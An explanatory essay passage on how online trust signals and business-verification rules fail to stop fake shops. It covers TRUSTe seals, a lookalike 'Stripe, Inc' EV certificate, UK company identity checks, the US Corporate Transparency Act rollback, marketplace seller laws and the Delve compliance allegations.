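TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study when an early version circulated, replying that on average 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe examined applicants, but they don't show how the successful ones compared with other sites. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor penalised conduct that TRUSTe's rules allowed. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it used personal data but set no limit on junk mail. In Edelman's test, giving one address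 to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, led to 485 emails a week. Visitors were unlikely to know that the seal didn't cover junk mail.

Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for its seal, and TRUSTe earned nothing from applicants it refused. Dubious sites had reason to apply, because a seal is most useful to a business that visitors would otherwise doubt. Edelman also found little sign that TRUSTe policed its members. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms of use prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

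People should stop trusting a worthless seal once they learn that it is worthless. Edelman suggests that they learn slowly, so later, worse members benefit from the reputation of the first ones. TRUSTe's membership fits this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and had to assume that sites that were trustworthy in 2006 had always been trustworthy.

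The rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better, with three failures among 287 sites. Edelman attributes this to closer examination of applicants, who had to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory complaint record. His evidence is thin, since an average group of that size would have had about seven failures. None of his regressions found a statistically significant effect, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate was negative. The programme had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants, so the closer examination also seems to have been hard to expand.

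The FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014. It alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008, while websites with its seal still described it as a non-profit. The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014) gives the payment as $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. The order still allows TRUSTe to set low standards, as long as it describes them accurately.

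### Displaying a seal that nobody awarded

The 50 sites in Edelman's study had obtained their seals properly. A shop that instead copies the picture of a seal breaks the law in Britain and the EU, which ban displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorisation.

The wording fits a stolen seal better than an invented one. If a shop draws its own gold badge reading "Verified Safe Store", no organisation exists that could have authorised it, and the shop could argue that the badge is only decoration. A regulator would probably answer that the badge implies approval by an outside body, or would rely on the general ban on misleading customers. Since 27 September 2026, EU law has banned sustainability labels that are not based on a certification scheme or set up by a public authority, but no such rule covers badges that vouch for a shop's honesty.

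The United States has no separate ban on unearned seals. The FTC can use Section 5 against any of them. It can also use the Impersonation Rule if the seal belongs to a real business or government body.

### A lawful certificate for the wrong Stripe

A seal is a picture that a website's owner adds to the page, whereas the browser checks a website's certificate. An ordinary certificate shows that whoever obtained it controls the web address. Before issuing the more expensive Extended Validation (EV) certificate, the issuer also had to confirm that a legally registered company was behind the site. Browsers used to show that company's name beside the address.

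In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll formed a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The well-known payment processor of the same name is incorporated in Delaware, and each state keeps its own register, so Kentucky had no reason to refuse. Carroll then obtained an EV certificate from the issuer Comodo. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes him as saying that the process took less than an hour of work and cost about $177, with $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. Visitors to his site could see "Stripe, Inc", his company's legal name, next to the address.

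Comodo revoked the certificate some months later, then decided that this had been a mistake. The company explained in *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (Sectigo, 2018) that an employee had revoked it because Carroll chose the name for its potential to confuse, but that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with it. It apologised and offered him a new certificate. It also planned to revoke certificates in future if the holder used a shared name for deceptive, criminal or harmful purposes, a policy that protects people only after somebody has noticed the deception.

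A second issuer also gave Carroll a certificate. Hardeman (2018) was "aghast" in a post to a Mozilla security policy mailing list, but another participant replied that the certificate complied fully with the rules. Both issuers had confirmed that a company existed, which was all the rules required. The same kind of confusion affected Deanna Newman's C'est la vie Jewellery in Ontario.

Browser makers soon stopped displaying the company name so prominently. Apple's Safari changed in 2018, and Google's Chrome followed in 2019 by moving the name into a panel that opens when the user clicks the lock icon. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, cited a large field experiment and earlier laboratory studies in which users did not seem to act more cautiously when the name was missing, for example by withholding a password or card number. The Chrome team also mentioned the risk of displaying "actively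 confusing company names", while accepting that no single study proved the indicator useless. Hofmann (2019) announced a similar change for Firefox in *Intent to Ship* and mentioned serious doubts about whether users notice when such an indicator is absent.

Lacking the mark puts a fake website at a disadvantage only if people expect honest websites to have it. Few customers of a linen-blouse shop would know whether to expect one.

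### Who runs a British company

Anyone can search the British register of companies for a company's name, number, date of formation and directors. A person could register as a director without proving who they were until 18 November 2025, when compulsory identity checks began under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023.

Directors must now verify their identity before a new company can form. People who control the company have 14 days from formation to do the same. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines these as people who, for instance, hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. Existing directors had to verify when their company next filed its annual confirmation statement, which spread the work over 12 months.

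Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that by 11 November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to that statement and another 11.4 percent were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The checks have also improved the existing data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports over 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate addresses among the people who control companies. Companies House aims to have every company either compliant or facing action by the end of March 2027, and plans to put a note on the public register when somebody has missed the deadline. The note would help buyers, because people who intend to disappear are probably more common among those who have not verified.

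In the first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, a government agency that investigates company misconduct, magistrates fined three directors £166, £307 and £80, plus costs and surcharges, on 16 September 2026, according to the agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of them had verified his own identity but let a colleague carry on unverified. The charges concerned verification and late filing, not deceiving customers. A dishonest operator could easily pay fines of this size, but persistent offenders also risk disqualification.

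The scheme also does not yet require people who file a company's documents to verify their identity, unless they are also a director or controller. According to Learn Signal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026), the government has delayed that requirement twice, and it will not start before November 2027.

Identity checks could make it much harder to use an invented person as a company director, but they do not cover the rest of the business persona. Emilia Carrière was supposedly the head of marketing at Coots & Boots, not a director, so the checks would not have covered her. Nor does Companies House check a website's claims about its customers or its craftsmen. The register can often help to test only one claim, the age of the business. If a shop claims to have traded in London since 2005 but its company was formed last spring, the difference needs explaining. The reason might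 be innocent, because many family businesses trade for years before they form a company.

Many honest sellers don't appear on the British register, because people who trade on their own account need not form a company. Most of the ghost stores don't appear either. Their operators seem to be abroad, and a foreign firm that sells to British customers online has to register only if it sets up a place of business in the country. A shopper who searches for Mabel & Daisy and finds no company therefore can't tell whether it is a fake boutique or a business run by two real women who have never incorporated.

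### The American retreat

In the United States, companies register with the states, most of which do not ask who owns them. Congress tried to fill the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of businesses.

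Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the requirement ended. Court orders suspended and restored it several times in the winter of 2024–25. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce penalties against US citizens or domestic companies, and an interim rule later that month exempted them. The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026. FinCEN also plans to delete the information that Americans had already reported. The government made the change by choice, since a federal appeals court had upheld the Corporate Transparency Act against a constitutional challenge in December 2025. A request for Supreme Court review was still pending in August 2026.

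The exemption depends on where the company was formed. A company formed abroad that registers to do business in an American state must still report its foreign owners. If the same people form a new company in Delaware or Kentucky, they have nothing to report. BlockNovas, the front that Silent Push linked to North Korean hackers, was formed in the United States.

The original law would have done little to help a householder in Texas find out who ran Horton Electrical, because the database was never open to the public. Police, regulators and some banks would have benefited. Banks must still identify the owners of a company that opens an account, although since February 2026 they no longer have to do so again each time the same customer opens another. A ghost store's bank may therefore know who owns the store when the buyer, and perhaps the government, does not.

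### Marketplaces and shops with their own websites

Other laws require online marketplaces to find out who sells on them. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, applies to sellers who, within a year, make at least 200 sales of new goods worth at least $5,000 in total on one marketplace. The marketplace must collect and verify their bank details, tax number, working email address and phone number, and a government document that confirms who they are. It must suspend sellers who do not cooperate. Sellers who take $20,000 or more a year must also give customers their name and contact details, although the marketplace may wait until after the purchase to show them.

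In September 2025 the company that runs Temu in the United States agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC allegations under the Act. The agency alleged that the company had not properly disclosed sellers' details in some parts of its service or given shoppers an adequate way to report suspicious sellers.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to sellers regardless of their sales. Since February 2024, a marketplace must obtain a trader's name, address, phone number, identity document, payment account and trade register entry before the trader can sell there. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that these details are reliable and complete, for instance against official databases. It must also show customers who the trader is. Small marketplaces are exempt, but others can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

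Both laws would make it harder for C'est La Vie to hide if it sold through a marketplace. It sold directly to customers from its own website. The EU has long required online shops to state their name, address and registration number, but a shop supplies these details itself and can falsify them.

Shopify's storefront service probably falls outside both laws, although Shopify is the obvious candidate to do the checking. Under the American definition, a marketplace must have an agreement with consumers about their use of the platform to buy things, but customers of a Shopify-built store usually deal only with the store. The EU law applies its trader checks to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders, not to companies that merely host a trader's website. Shopify's own shopping app, which lets people browse many stores, looks much more like a marketplace.

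Advertising is the other point where an outside company deals with the seller. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users in the EU on whose behalf they are showing an advert and who paid for it, but this rule does not oblige platforms to verify that information. A Facebook user in Ireland might therefore see only the name "Mabel & Daisy" listed as the payer for a Mabel & Daisy advert.

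### When the documents are fakes

Banks, payment companies and marketplaces often hire specialist firms to verify businesses. These firms check a business against official registers and examine copies of documents such as passports, utility bills and bank statements. Generative AI threatens the document checks. In November 2024 the US Treasury warned financial institutions that since 2023 it had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes, especially forged identity documents meant to get past customer checks.

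The risk from forged identity documents depends on whether the checker looks only at a picture or also at something the forger can't make. Companies House says the British identity check accepts a biometric passport from any country, a UK photo driving licence and certain immigration documents. A biometric passport has a chip with a digital signature from the government that issued it, and an image generator can't produce that signature. A British driving licence has no such chip, but the authorities can compare its details with the issuing agency's records. Neither precaution works when a real person lends or sells their identity.

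Documents from private organisations, such as the bank statements that Joonko's founder allegedly forged, are easier to fake. Better software for spotting altered files might have helped the investor who received them, but the investor could also have asked the bank to send the statements directly, with the customer's permission, so that the founder had no chance to alter them.

### The allegations against Delve

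Many software buyers in the United States ask the seller for a SOC 2 report to learn whether their data will be safe. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's security measures. Unlike a register entry, this is a check on whether what a business says about itself is true. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain such reports quickly. It raised $32 million in July 2025.

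In March 2026 an anonymous author, writing as an employee of a Delve customer, accused Delve of faking the audit process (deepdelver 2026, *Delve*). The author says that several customers investigated together after somebody emailed them leaked audit reports. Delve allegedly invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. The author also alleges that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients had gone through one of two audit firms in the previous six months, and that both firms simply approved what they received.

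The allegation closest to a fabricated business persona concerns trust pages, where companies publicly list their security measures. The author says a new Delve customer could publish a complete page before doing any work. The page for the author's own company listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, and data recovery exercises. The company had done neither, and the list stayed the same after it finished Delve's process.

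Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the security measures and write the final opinions. It also said that the board minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit, and that similar wording across reports was to be expected because companies follow the same standards.

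Delve conceded more in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised to customers and said the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He announced free repeat audits, the removal of audit firms that did not meet Delve's standards, and a halt to any automation that interacted with audits. He also said the evidence pointed to a malicious attacker who had become a customer under false pretences, stolen internal data and quoted it out of context.

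These concessions support some of the criticism of the auditors but are not an admission that reports were fake. A theft would not make the leaked documents false. Neither statement addresses the claim about trust pages.

*The Delve Scandal* (2026), a hostile account on the website of Captain Compliance, another compliance company, reports that the start-up programme Y Combinator asked Delve to leave around 3 April 2026. It quotes a leaked message from Y Combinator's chief executive about a breakdown of trust among founders. By then Delve had also been accused of passing off another start-up's open-source software as its own. Delve replied that the licence allowed commercial use and that it had substantially rebuilt the software. Because this separate accusation may have contributed to the expulsion, the expulsion is weak evidence about the audits.

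Delve advertises AI agents that gather evidence and write reports. The anonymous author says the product contained hardly any AI and was mostly pre-filled forms, while Delve points to more than 600 automated tests. If the author is right, templates were enough to produce the false evidence.

Delve reassured the author's company by repeatedly naming well-known customers such as the software start-up Lovable, and the company assumed that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, it must be doing something right. The company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week, and its trust page helped it win contracts. These admissions make the author's account more believable because they also count against the author's employer. The buyers who signed those contracts relied on a page that neither Delve nor the author's company had checked.
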